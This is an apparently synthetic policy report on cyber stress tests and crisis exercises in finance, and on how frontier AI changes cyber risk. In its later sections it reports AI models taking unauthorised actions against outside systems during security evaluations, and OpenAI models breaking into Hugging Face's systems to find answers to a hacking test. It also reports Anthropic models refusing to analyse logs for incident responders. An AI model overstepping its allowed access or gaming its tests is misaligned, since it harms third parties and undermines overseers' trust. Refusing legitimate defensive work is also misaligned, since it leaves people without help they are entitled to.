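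The Bank had been studying AI and talking to firms about it, but most of the work Breeden described was monitoring, and the committee had asked for a test. The closest thing to a test came from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a body of firms and authorities that the Bank co-chairs. Its AI taskforce had published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology. Firms could use these in their own exercises, but Breeden reported no results from such exercises.

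Her letter also shows how the Bank saw the danger that spring. Of the Financial Policy Committee's four areas of concern about AI, three involved the financial sector's own use of it and only one involved the cyber threat from outside. Breeden wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the system, although this could change quickly. That was reassuring about banks' trading and lending, but much less so about attackers, who can use AI whether or not banks have adopted it.

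### Attackers' AI becomes the main concern

The emphasis changed within weeks, as the newest models proved able to carry out multi-stage attacks. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They asked boards to understand the risk and pay for the response, including work on systems too old to receive security updates. They said firms should find and fix software flaws faster, and prepare for suppliers to report many more of them. Firms should also limit what an attacker could reach, consider automated defences that work at the speed of an AI attack, and be ready to recover quickly. The statement worked within existing resilience rules.

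By July the Bank was saying that frontier AI significantly increased the risk to financial stability. Some of its evidence came from companies using AI defensively, to find flaws in software. According to the Bank, the AI company Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them, or about 7 per cent, to the software's maintainers. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which normally discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, disclosed 26 in its May update, and AI had found most of the underlying problems.

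Finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them, so the backlog of unfixed flaws is a useful measure of whether defenders are keeping up with attackers. A firm that can check and fix 100 flaws a month keeps up if it learns of 80. If AI doubles the number it learns of to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 720 after a year, which gives attackers more flaws to exploit even though the firm is working at full capacity.

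The Bank of England built three indicative scenarios around this race. In the best case, AI's offensive abilities do not improve or spread too fast and defenders adapt in time. The backlog stays roughly stable, but firms have to patch constantly and may come to depend on a few AI companies for defence. In the middle case, large firms cope but smaller suppliers do not, so the damage comes through shared software, shared services and sectors such as energy and telecoms. In the worst case, AI improves rapidly, criminals obtain it quickly and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog rises sharply, attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms, and suppliers cannot help all their clients at once.

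The Bank expects much faster patching to cause more errors and outages in all three cases. An outage caused by a rushed patch is therefore a strong candidate for a test scenario, because preparing for it would be worthwhile in any of them. The evidence for the worst case is weaker. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests behind the July report, the models attacked networks that nobody was actively defending. The Bank accepted that this limited what the results showed, but told firms not to assume that the limitation would last.

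Later events supported that caution. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial* (Martin, 2026) reports that advanced models took unauthorised actions against outside systems during security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute. At the end of August, Bailey, the Bank's governor, repeated his call to prepare for several firms failing together. This time he spoke as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks. The Bank of England's November report adds to its account of the risks the difficulty of controlling AI agents, singly and in groups, which an exercise based only on human attackers would leave out.

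### The plan for 2027

The November report also confirmed that CORST will include a frontier AI scenario in 2027, according to Business Quarter. The Bank will look at how individual firms and the whole sector respond to an AI-related disruption and restore services, and how the disruption affects financial stability. In December 2026 the authorities were to practise their own coordination in a separate exercise on simultaneous AI incidents.

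Firms seem to accept the need for the test, and few managers seem likely to dismiss it as far-fetched. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years. The Bank cannot use this figure to decide how severe to make the scenario, because it combines the "moderate" and "high" answers and reflects only what firms expect.

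In the meantime, the regulators are also giving firms more guidance. In November they published non-binding practices because the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack is shrinking, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). A separate consultation on managing cyber risk runs until 26 February 2027. It explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones.

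The 2027 scenario will meet only part of the Treasury Committee's demand, because the committee asked about market shocks and CORST tests operational disruption. A market test would fit better in the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, in which banks, insurers and investment funds work out how they would react to the same shock. In October 2026, AI turmoil was one option for the next of these exercises, but the Bank had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a wider recession, so it covers investors losing faith in AI but not AI systems making a market fall worse.

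The slowness of the Bank's tests may be a bigger problem than their scope. CST22 took about 15 months from announcement to published findings, and CORST26 should take about as long from its launch. On the same timetable, the findings of a frontier AI test would probably be published in 2028. At the rate METR estimated in early 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about 13-fold in 15 months. A scenario that specifies what the attackers' AI can do might therefore be too mild by the time the findings are published, although the trend may not hold, and banks' problems with disconnecting and prioritising payments will not go out of date so quickly. The Bank could reduce the problem by specifying the damage, such as four banks losing their payment systems for two days, rather than the AI's exact abilities.

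### Candour without a pass mark

Breeden and Mackinnon explain that the Financial Policy Committee made CST22 exploratory because cyber stress testing was relatively new. CST24 suggests that exploratory tests also encourage candour. Some firms told the Bank that in a crisis they would process nothing, partly because they had misread the FCA's rules. A bank would probably not volunteer this in a test that set its capital requirement. The misunderstanding was easy to correct once the FCA knew of it. The Bank has never run a graded version for comparison, so this effect is plausible but unmeasured.

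Changing the scenario each time also makes the tests harder to game. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac faced the same published stress-test model for years while their business changed. The UK tests have covered corrupted retail payments, an attack on settlement and a cloud failure, and no firm could have prepared for all of these by learning one formula.

The drawback is that outsiders learn very little about how resilient the system is. In 2009 the Federal Reserve published a figure for each bank, but the Bank of England publishes themes, and "some participants" could mean three firms or 20. Outsiders can't tell what share of payments would have missed the deadline, or whether the system did better in 2024 than in 2022. Even the Bank's private comparisons are harder when firms adapt the scenario to their own business.

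Findings alone do not seem to change behaviour quickly. After CST22 the Bank urged firms to identify and prioritise their critical payments, and emphasised the industry's joint response plan. In CST24 some firms still would not prioritise any payments, and the Bank was still worried that front-line staff did not know the plan. This evidence is limited because the first test covered retail payments and the second wholesale ones, and the participants may have differed. The Bank could settle this by repeating part of an old test.

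It would be too early to set a full pass mark for frontier AI, since nobody knows how severe the scenario should be and some missed deadlines are already allowed under the tolerance. But the Bank could, without grading anyone, publish anonymous totals showing how many firms would have made their critical payments on the due date and how many relied on the same supplier to do it. For now, any pressure on an individual firm to improve has to come from its supervisors, who can require it to show that it can stay within its own tolerances.

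## Tests on banks' real systems: CBEST and the ECB's 2024 recovery test

The Bank of England's cyber stress tests assume that an attack has already succeeded, so they don't measure how hard it would be to carry out. UK regulators test that separately through CBEST, a programme in which specialists attack the live systems of important financial firms with permission from a few senior people. In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) tested how banks recover from an attack, and required 28 of them to show that they could restore their systems.

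Tests like these can reveal where staff depart from official procedures. In a tabletop exercise, a manager explaining how the helpdesk resets passwords will probably describe the official procedure, whereas a tester who phones the helpdesk learns whether staff follow it.

### How a CBEST assessment works

A CBEST assessment is a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. Regulators usually choose the firm as part of routine supervision, but a firm can also volunteer, and regulators can ask for a test after an incident. The average project takes nine to 12 months, according to *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's guide for participating firms.

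In the first phase, which takes about six weeks, the firm appoints a small control group to run the project and hires accredited outside specialists. It also chooses which important services the test will cover and identifies the systems they depend on. The invented bank from the payday example might choose wage payments, which depend on the database of payees' account details. Choosing services first keeps the testers focused on systems that matter to the economy, even if others might be easier to break into.

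A threat-intelligence company then spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the firm and what attackers could learn about it from outside. It uses these findings to write scenarios, such as criminals getting in through a supplier or an employee abusing their access. The penetration testers check that they can carry out the scenarios.

The simulated attack takes about 14 weeks. Only the control group knows about it, because security staff who expected an attack would watch more closely than usual. If the secret gets out, the group has to tell the regulator immediately. The group can halt the test at any time if it might damage a system or disrupt a service. This safeguard makes live testing tolerable but limits the findings. Testers may show they could reach the payments database, but not how the bank would cope without it.

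In the last phase, which takes about four weeks, the firm completes its plan for fixing the weaknesses, and the regulator then supervises the fixes. The Bank advises firms to check that each fix, once installed, works and reduces the risk.

### What the testers found in 2025

Testers used 469 successful tactics in 13 assessments in 2025, an average of 36 per assessment (Bank of England, 2025). One attack can involve many tactics, from tricking an employee to moving between computers, so the total is not a count of separate break-ins. The Bank doesn't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It had not published this kind of analysis before, so they also can't compare the total with earlier years.

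The types of weakness are more informative than the total, and most of them also appear in the Bank of England's findings from the year before.

| Area | Weaknesses in 2025 | Weaknesses a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Inconsistent settings, unpatched systems, poor encryption of stored data | Inconsistent settings, unpatched systems |
| Credentials and access | Weak passwords, passwords in plain text, accounts with too many privileges | The same, plus important systems that required only one proof of identity |
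| Detection and response | Poorly tuned monitoring, failure to notice data leaving the network | The same, plus difficulty containing the testers after detecting them |
| Segmentation | Too few barriers between critical systems, or between development and live systems | Much the same |
| Staff | Falling for phishing, keeping passwords in spreadsheets, helpdesks that barely checked who was calling | Falling for phishing, revealing too much on social media, leaving passwords on shared drives |

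These weaknesses make one another worse. A password found in a spreadsheet is of limited use if the account has few privileges and barriers divide the network. If the account gives access to everything, the main risk to the intruder is getting caught, and poor monitoring makes that less likely. The testers imitated state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of these weaknesses would help a much less capable attacker.

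The Bank does not say how many firms had each weakness, and different firms may have taken part in the two years. The findings therefore show that basic failures persist in the sector, but not whether they are becoming less common or whether firms fix what testers find.

Firms rated themselves much higher on threat intelligence, the work of collecting and using information about likely attackers. In 2025 their average scores beat their targets in all four areas assessed. They rated their day-to-day intelligence operations highest, though these had been among the lowest-scoring areas a year earlier. The change may reflect a different group of firms more than any improvement.

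The scores and the simulated attacks measure different things, so the results don't necessarily show that firms overrate their security. A bank can know which gang is targeting it and still keep passwords in a spreadsheet. Planning, the area in which firms scored themselves lowest, may link the scores to the attack results. The Bank of England warns that weak planning can lead a firm to produce intelligence that doesn't match what the business needs. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described how a criminal group called Scattered Spider persuades helpdesk staff to reset passwords. A bank's analysts might report this promptly and accurately, but the report won't protect the bank unless somebody changes how the helpdesk checks callers.

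### The ECB makes banks restore their systems

The ECB's cyber resilience stress test began in January 2024 and covered 109 banks. In the scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. The ECB also told 28 of the banks to carry out an actual recovery test and provide evidence that it had worked. Supervisors visited these 28 banks.

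The test covered response and recovery. Banks had to show they could activate their crisis plans, work out which services the attack had affected, keep customers and the police informed, and operate with workarounds. They then had to show they could restore backed-up data, coordinate with their main suppliers and get the affected systems running again.

A recovery test can change the result of a modelled test. The invented bank exceeds its tolerance if its payments are down for more than about 14 hours. It would pass a modelled test based on its plan to restore the database in ten hours, but fail if engineers tried the restoration and needed 16.

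The ECB (2024) concluded in July that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. It told banks to work on business continuity, backups and oversight of external providers, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024). Some banks had already fixed problems the exercise exposed. The ECB also said that banks should be able to meet their own recovery objectives, which suggests that some could not.

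The ECB named no banks and did not say how many of the 28 restored their systems or how long they took. It used the results in its annual review of each bank, but not in its guidance on how much capital banks should hold. The other 81 banks described their ability to recover but did not have to demonstrate it. The ECB had both written answers and test results from the 28, so it could compare the two to judge how far to trust the other banks' descriptions. If banks with confident answers also recovered quickly, a questionnaire might be enough for most banks in future.

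### How quickly do the results go out of date?

The main objection to these tests is that they are infrequent and show a bank's defences only at one moment. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that it classes as critical to undergo a full threat-led test every three years, according to QA Financial's *Threat led pentesting goes far beyond traditional compliance checks*. The requirement builds on TIBER-EU, a framework similar to CBEST that the ECB developed with national authorities. In *Financial Service Providers Need To Catch Up On Tlpt* (2025), a press release carried by Kalkine Media, Keith Poyser called a test every three years "ineffective, irrelevant and immediately out of date" and recommended monthly or weekly testing. The security industry would profit from more frequent tests, but the objection is reasonable,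 because over three years a bank replaces software, changes suppliers and hires new staff, while attackers learn new methods.

However, frequent testing and threat-led testing find different weaknesses. Software can scan a network for known flaws every week, but it can't easily show whether security staff would notice a patient intruder who uses a real employee's password. A threat-led test can show this, but it takes nine months or more, so it makes sense to do both. The consultancy EY, which sells these services, describes regular scanning and ordinary penetration tests as options for firms that are too small for threat-led testing.

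The Bank of England also accepts part of the objection. It describes good security as "not a one-time exercise" and tells firms to look for the causes of what testers find. If a bank only deletes the spreadsheet of passwords, staff may create another next month, so the test has a more lasting benefit if the bank gives them a convenient and secure place to store passwords.

For this reason, bad results tend to stay useful for longer than good ones. If testers get in, the bank learns about a habit or design fault that will probably persist until somebody corrects it, whereas a failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't get in during those 14 weeks. Another team might have tried something else, which is one reason the Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between assessments. Supervisors should therefore treat a good result as weak evidence after a year or two, especially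 if the bank has changed its systems.

### When attackers have frontier AI

Frontier AI makes the snapshot problem worse because it leaves firms less time to fix a flaw before somebody exploits it. According to *When machines attack* (2026), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, the basics of good security stay the same, but firms have to apply them much faster.

In July 2026 Bailey said that advanced models still struggled to operate reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC now considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. By that standard, the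 13 CBEST assessments would probably be out of date as a guide to how hard the firms would be to attack today. But fixing the weaknesses they found has become more urgent, because some weaknesses survive when no capable attacker has had time to look for them, and AI lets attackers search quickly.

How quickly a bank must detect an attack also depends on how fast the attacker moves. Suppose an intruder needs five days to get from a stolen password to the payment system, and the bank's monitoring raises the alarm after two. The bank then has three days to stop the attack. If AI cuts the five days to five hours, the same monitoring raises the alarm almost two days too late. Testers working at human speed might still report that the bank had detected them in time.

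Defenders can use AI to test themselves, so the frequent testing that Poyser wanted is becoming more practical. But frequent testing also adds to the backlog of flaws awaiting repair. Firms using frontier AI also told the FCA that experts might discount a substantial proportion of the models' findings.

Business Quarter gives no details of how the Bank of England will revise CBEST. One obvious difficulty is that testers may still be working on a scenario several months after the intelligence company wrote it, by which time criminals may have better AI models. Letting testers update the attackers' abilities during the project would help, and the guide already allows them to add new intelligence as they go.

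Another question is whether testers should use AI agents themselves. Agents would make the test more realistic, but the control group must be able to stop it, and an agent might exceed its instructions, as some did in AI companies' own security evaluations, before anyone could intervene. Testers could instead run the agents on a copy of the bank's network, but a copy has no staff to deceive and may not include the forgotten accounts and hurried changes that have built up over years in the real one. A reasonable compromise would be to use agents to find routes through the copy and have human testers try the most promising ones on the live systems.

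Recovery tests will matter more if attacks become harder to prevent. Bailey said the Bank was considering whether to expect stronger recovery options for the most critical systems. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm rebuilds its systems from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service. Either could look convincing in a plan but fail in practice, so the Bank should ask firms to try them, as the ECB asked banks to try restoring data.

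### The American reliance on tabletop exercises

US regulators encourage tabletop exercises but have no equivalent of CBEST, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The Treasury planned to co-host some exercises for small banks, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US regulators, has endorsed them as a way to assess firms' readiness for a crisis.

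There is a practical case for this, because the United States has thousands of small banks and few of them could afford a secret project lasting most of a year. Bowman, of the Fed, has argued against imposing expectations designed for the largest banks on smaller and simpler ones. But small banks' limits are a poor reason to exempt the largest ones. UK regulators also treat firms differently by size, and in 2024 they introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, to bring threat-led testing to a wider range of firms.

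A tabletop exercise could expose some of the problems that CBEST found. In the 2024 findings, some firms lacked suitable communication channels for responding to an incident, so an intruder could watch them coordinate. Managers would probably discover this if a facilitator told them that the attackers were reading their email and asked how they would contact one another. They would be much less likely to discover that their monitoring software was failing to detect data theft, because nobody in the room would know about it.

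UK regulators publish only anonymous findings, and there are no comparable American results, so this evidence doesn't show that British banks are more secure than American ones. US regulators could narrow the gap without copying all of CBEST by asking a sample of large banks to restore a core system from backup and time how long it takes.

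## Exercises in shared crisis response: CISA, Quantum Dawn VIII and the G7

After a bank restores its payment system, other banks still have to agree to reconnect to it, suppliers have to say whether their systems are clean, and regulators may have to decide whether markets stay open. Testing one bank's defences or backups shows little about this, so governments and trade bodies also run exercises in which many organisations respond to the same crisis. For more than a decade, the organisers of these exercises have concluded that participants need to share information better. In the summer of 2026, AI agents left their developers' test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, providing a real case to compare with the exercises.

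### CISA's two AI exercises

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to CISA. They came from AI developers such as OpenAI, security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, and government bodies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The scenario was a cyber attack on an AI-enabled system, and the participants worked through how they would share information about it and respond together.

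An attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from a typical hack, participants said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). One reason is that the only symptom may be odd behaviour, because an attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from, or hide instructions in the text it reads, without breaking anything that ordinary monitoring would notice. The evidence may also be split between companies. A bank that uses the model sees its strange answers, the developer understands how the model works, and a cloud company may hold the logs. None of them can easily tell an attack from an ordinary error without the others.

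Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact in the private sector after an AI incident, and had helped companies do the same with the government. This was the clearest result. Knowing whom to contact before an attack saves time and justifies a four-hour exercise, but it is a small part of the problem.

Scale AI hosted a second exercise later that year. Companies that were integrating AI into critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Testing a draft was sensible, because confusing instructions are easier to fix before a crisis than during one. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains how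 companies can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and what the agency may do with the reports. The announcement credits the exercises with refining the playbook but gives no example of a change, so it is hard to tell how much the test contributed.

### Was "information sharing" the right problem?

In *Thoughts*, Joseph Lucas, who took part, supported CISA's programme and praised how the agency ran the exercise, but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to work on. Government departments have different powers and data, a cloud provider's interests differ from those of a security vendor, and a single group may contain a firm's suppliers, customers and competitors. Lucas could imagine engaging with any of the participants in some situation, but found it hard to define one protocol for telling all of them at once.

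Lucas suggested asking what each organisation lacks and what it would lose by sharing information. Organisations may hold back because the risks of sharing seem greater than the benefits, in which case another channel would not help. The invented bank's staff could fairly safely tell its software supplier which version failed, but telling a competitor that criminals have altered the bank's payment records would be risky. A protocol that covers only the safer kind of message would be less ambitious than a general playbook, but people would be more likely to use it.

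Lucas also doubted that AI incidents were so different from other cyber incidents. On this view, AI is a technique used in banking or medicine, and those fields can adapt their existing arrangements to it. US agencies later took a partly different view. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre published voluntary guidance for AI developers in October 2026. The agencies wrote that the summer's incidents had shown the importance of traditional security but also raised new questions about response and reporting, mainly because the systems could act autonomously and were good at hacking.

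### The playbook after 2025

CISA called the playbook a "living document" and promised regular updates. There is little public sign of them, and the conditions for using the playbook have worsened.

The playbook relies on companies volunteering information, which they do more readily if the law protects them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed legal obstacles that had discouraged them. Congress let the act expire in September 2025 and then revived it through short extensions, the latest running to September 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. It is hard for a company's lawyers to base a reporting procedure on legal protection that may expire within months.

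In October 2026, CISA was still recovering from major cuts to its workforce (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). It was also absent from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. Experts warned that the task force might struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). By late 2026, it was less clear that companies should call CISA about an AI incident, as the exercises had taught them to do.

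On 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies and find ways to encourage voluntary information sharing, because the government feared it knew too little about growing threats. Geller (2026) writes in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that the problem could get worse if "a key law expires", presumably the 2015 act. Nearly two years after CISA published the playbook, the government was still trying to obtain the information the playbook was meant to bring in.

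### Quantum Dawn VIII: four crises in three days

Finance has a longer history of such exercises. SIFMA, the main trade association for US investment banks and brokers, has run the Quantum Dawn series since 2011. The scenarios have changed with the industry's concerns. In 2013 players practised closing the stock market during an attack, and in 2015 they practised keeping it open. The 2023 edition simulated an outage at a fictional cloud-based company that the industry used to trade US government bonds.

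Quantum Dawn VIII took place from 4 to 6 November 2025. SIFMA (2026) counted nearly 1,000 participants from more than 100 institutions, including banks, central banks and law enforcement agencies. The scenario included a Category 5 hurricane, a severed transatlantic cable, an outage at an organisation that processes trades, and a state cyber attack that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. The event combined a tabletop exercise with discussions inside each firm, live polls and expert panels.

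When crises overlap, a bank may need the same people for each of them. Suppose the invented bank has 15 trained crisis staff and needs 12 of them in a cyber attack, eight to run its own response and four to deal with regulators and other banks. If a hurricane keeps a third of the staff at home, only ten are left for 12 jobs, even though the bank's plan for each crisis was adequate by itself. This helps explain why one of the main findings was about passes that let essential staff through police cordons. SIFMA wants a successor to the existing pass scheme.

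The cable cut was the hardest part for the players, according to SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026). The organisers concluded that firms needed to understand their dependence on other companies' infrastructure and spread their people and systems across more places. They also told firms to practise disconnecting from one another and reconnecting. British firms had struggled with decisions about disconnecting and reconnecting in the Bank of England's 2024 test, so the difficulty is probably not specific to one country's rules.

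SIFMA also reported that the industry was confident in its ability to respond. This is weak evidence of resilience, because it comes from people who discussed a crisis and answered polls, and a trade association has a reason to present its members well. In the 2017 edition, firms spent the first day practising their technical response on simulated systems, which would be a better test of that confidence than a poll.

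Adding crises to a scenario makes it more severe but less plausible, unless several of them share a cause. A hurricane and a state's cyber attack are separate events, although a hostile state might choose to attack during a storm. AI is a more plausible single cause of many simultaneous failures. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* that the Board's August 2026 letter called on firms and authorities to prepare for several firms failing together. In the letter, Bailey warned that frontier AI could undermine confidence in the whole market, especially because so many firms rely on a few suppliers. For exercise designers, this amounts to a request for more severe scenarios in which one fault reaches many firms, rather than several unrelated disasters.

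### SIMEX26 and Denmark's slower test

The UK's SIMEX26 has a scenario of this kind, the failure of a cloud provider. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, the body of firms and authorities that also wrote the two AI attack scenarios, runs the SIMEX series of simulations. The previous one, SIMEX 24, was more severe than most exercises. Players had to respond to an infrastructure failure that would require the whole financial sector to shut down and restart (Bank of England, 2024).

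The organisers of SIMEX26 have not published findings, but the Bank of England's findings from the related CORST26 stress test may eventually show something about both exercises.

Cyber Storm IX, an American exercise that CISA ran in April 2024, also dealt with the cloud, though its simulated attackers exploited customers' badly configured accounts. Over three days, more than 2,200 people at over 200 organisations, many of them in food and agriculture, responded from their own workplaces. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), many customers were surprised to learn how little a cloud provider can see of what they keep on its machines. Providers design their services this way for privacy. During a cloud failure, a bank may therefore wait for its provider to identify damaged payment records when only the bank can do so.

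In 2025, Denmark's central bank and financial regulator tried a slower kind of exercise with 11 banks, IT companies and other firms. In the scenario, an attacker had gradually altered securities trading data for weeks before anyone noticed, so the backups might also be wrong. Participants completed written tasks over an extended period, met for live crisis sessions, and could try a response within their own organisation before testing it with the others. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026) contrasts this with the usual one-day exercise, which creates realistic stress but leaves little time to examine a decision. However, the slower format takes too much work to repeat often.

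The extra time seems to have produced more specific findings. Most firms' plans assume that the rest of the sector is working normally, so several plans can fail together even if each is sound. Firms also found it hard to run their own crisis team while contributing people to the sector's joint one. Each firm controlled only part of the recovery, and they had to agree on how to check one another's data before the market could reopen. The attack had affected them to different degrees, so there was no obvious time for them all to restart.

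The Danish authorities and firms then began work on a joint playbook for a breakdown in securities trading, coordinated public communication, and shared plans for other scenarios. It is too early to know whether these will work. But a specific task, such as agreeing on how to validate one another's trading data, is easier to complete than a general one, such as improving information sharing.

### The G7 and the exercises still to come

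When a cyber attack hits banks in several countries, foreign regulators also need to know. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together the members' financial authorities, completed an exercise on 18 May 2026 about a large-scale attack across G7 countries. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), published on 31 July, said the exercise had concluded successfully and demonstrated the group's commitment to resilience. An exercise can succeed by exposing serious problems or by going smoothly, and banks would prepare differently in each case.

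On 16 October, the day after G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok, the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. Officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The UK authorities' coordination exercise was due in December 2026, according to Business Quarter.

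Public findings exist mostly for the exercises that were not mainly about AI.

| Exercise | When | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm IX | April 2024 | After-action report, September 2024 |
| CISA's two AI tabletops | 2024 | First scenario; playbook, January 2025 |
| Denmark's sector test | 2025 | Report, July 2026 |
| Quantum Dawn VIII | November 2025 | After-action report, March 2026 |
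| G7 cross-border exercise | May 2026 | Statement that it concluded successfully |
| SIMEX26 | 2026 | Scenario only |
| UK authorities' exercise | Due December 2026 | Announcement only |
| G7 AI tabletops | No date | Announcement only |

There is a good argument for secrecy, since a list of what regulators failed to do would interest attackers. But SIFMA and the Danish authorities published useful lessons without naming the firms that struggled, and the G7 could do the same.

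### Why organisers keep finding the same problem

Six of the eight findings in the Cyber Storm IX report concern how organisations report incidents, share information or coordinate. SIFMA drew a similar lesson from Quantum Dawn VIII and planned to build a global directory or emergency notification system. British organisers had called for better communication after Waking Shark II, a 2013 exercise for wholesale banks, according to ITPro's *UK banks must work better together to ward off cyber attacks*. If the exercises have been exposing the same fault since 2013, they may be changing very little.

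Some evidence counts against this. Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019) says that after the SIMEX exercise of November 2018, the organisers reported that firms and authorities had implemented the recommendations from the previous one. The organisers were judging their own programme, but this is still a direct report of change. CISA's tabletops also led to a playbook, and Denmark's test led to three new projects. Exercises do seem to produce the committees, directories and documents that their reports recommend.

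The repetition also stems partly from what organisers look for. Three of the four objectives of CISA's AI tabletops mention information sharing, and people who spend a day trying to coordinate with strangers will nearly always notice problems with their communication. Because organisers make each scenario different and often harder, firms could improve steadily and still receive the same criticism every two years.

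Even if everyone followed the recommendations, much of the problem would remain, because the organisation that shares a warning pays for it while others benefit. Suppose the invented bank is one of 11 banks and criminals attack it first. Warning the others would cost it £1 million in legal advice, awkward questions and lost customers, and would save each of the other ten £500,000. The banks as a group would be £4 million better off, but the first bank would be £1 million worse off, so it would have a reason to wait even with a better directory.

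Legal protection and reciprocity would make the first victim of an attack more likely to warn other banks. Legal protection might reduce the cost of a warning from £1 million to, say, £200,000, which is why the uncertainty over the 2015 act matters. With reciprocity, if each bank is the first victim once in 11 attacks and all of them share, each pays £1 million once and saves £500,000 ten times, a net gain of £4 million. This works only while each bank trusts the others to keep sharing. Similarly, Cyber Storm participants thought companies might report attacks sooner if the government gave them broader and faster information in return. They also preferred familiar networks and established relationships, which fits the need for trust, since people more easily trust those they have dealt with before.

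Information sharing is a hard problem, and most exercises work on the easier part of it. How much they have improved that part is unknown, because organisers rarely measure it. The Cyber Storm report cites a 2023 study in which Congress's auditors called for performance measures for information sharing. As a simple measure, the controllers of an exercise could give one firm the first sign of an attack and record how many hours pass before the other firms know enough to protect themselves. If they repeated this in every edition, a fall from 20 hours to five would be good evidence of progress.

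### How information flowed after the 2026 incidents

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models were being tested on their hacking abilities and had searched for the answers to the test.

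Accounts give different impressions of how quickly OpenAI realised what had happened. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI first said its security team had discovered unusual activity, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its side, and that the two teams had then connected. This makes the discovery sound fairly prompt, but Reuters reported that OpenAI took more than a week to realise what had happened, by which time Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI (Paganini, 2026, in *Reuters*). Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face. That figure is approximate because, according to Fortune (2026), neither company had given the exact date of the attack by late July.

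OpenAI had taken part in CISA's first AI exercise two years earlier, so it should have known whom to call. But if Reuters is right, OpenAI did not know for most of those ten days that it had anything to report. Hugging Face could not call OpenAI either, because it did not know where the agent came from. A playbook for voluntary sharing is written for organizations that already have the information and must decide whether to pass it on. In this case the missing step was detection, where Lucas had said defenders make the largest gains.

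Sharing worked better in other respects. Hugging Face published its account within days, before it had identified the culprit and while it was still checking whether customers' data was affected, so others could look for a similar intruder. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* added findings in stages from July to September, including about other organisations its models had affected. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security matter, but later concluded that its models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. Security teams can use technical details of the attack to block an intruder's route, but because the models' behaviour was part of the problem, other AI developers also need to be told what kind of training or test led to it.

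During the response, Hugging Face also tried to analyse its logs with two of Anthropic's models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, Tom's Hardware reports. It then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face benefited from having a model without the same restrictions, although regulators worry about open-weight models. A tabletop discussion would probably have missed the problem, because staff might have said that they would use AI to read the logs and nobody would have had a reason to object. Developers could prevent a repeat by giving incident responders approved access in advance, and an organisation can check its own tools in an afternoon by testing them on the logs of an old attack.

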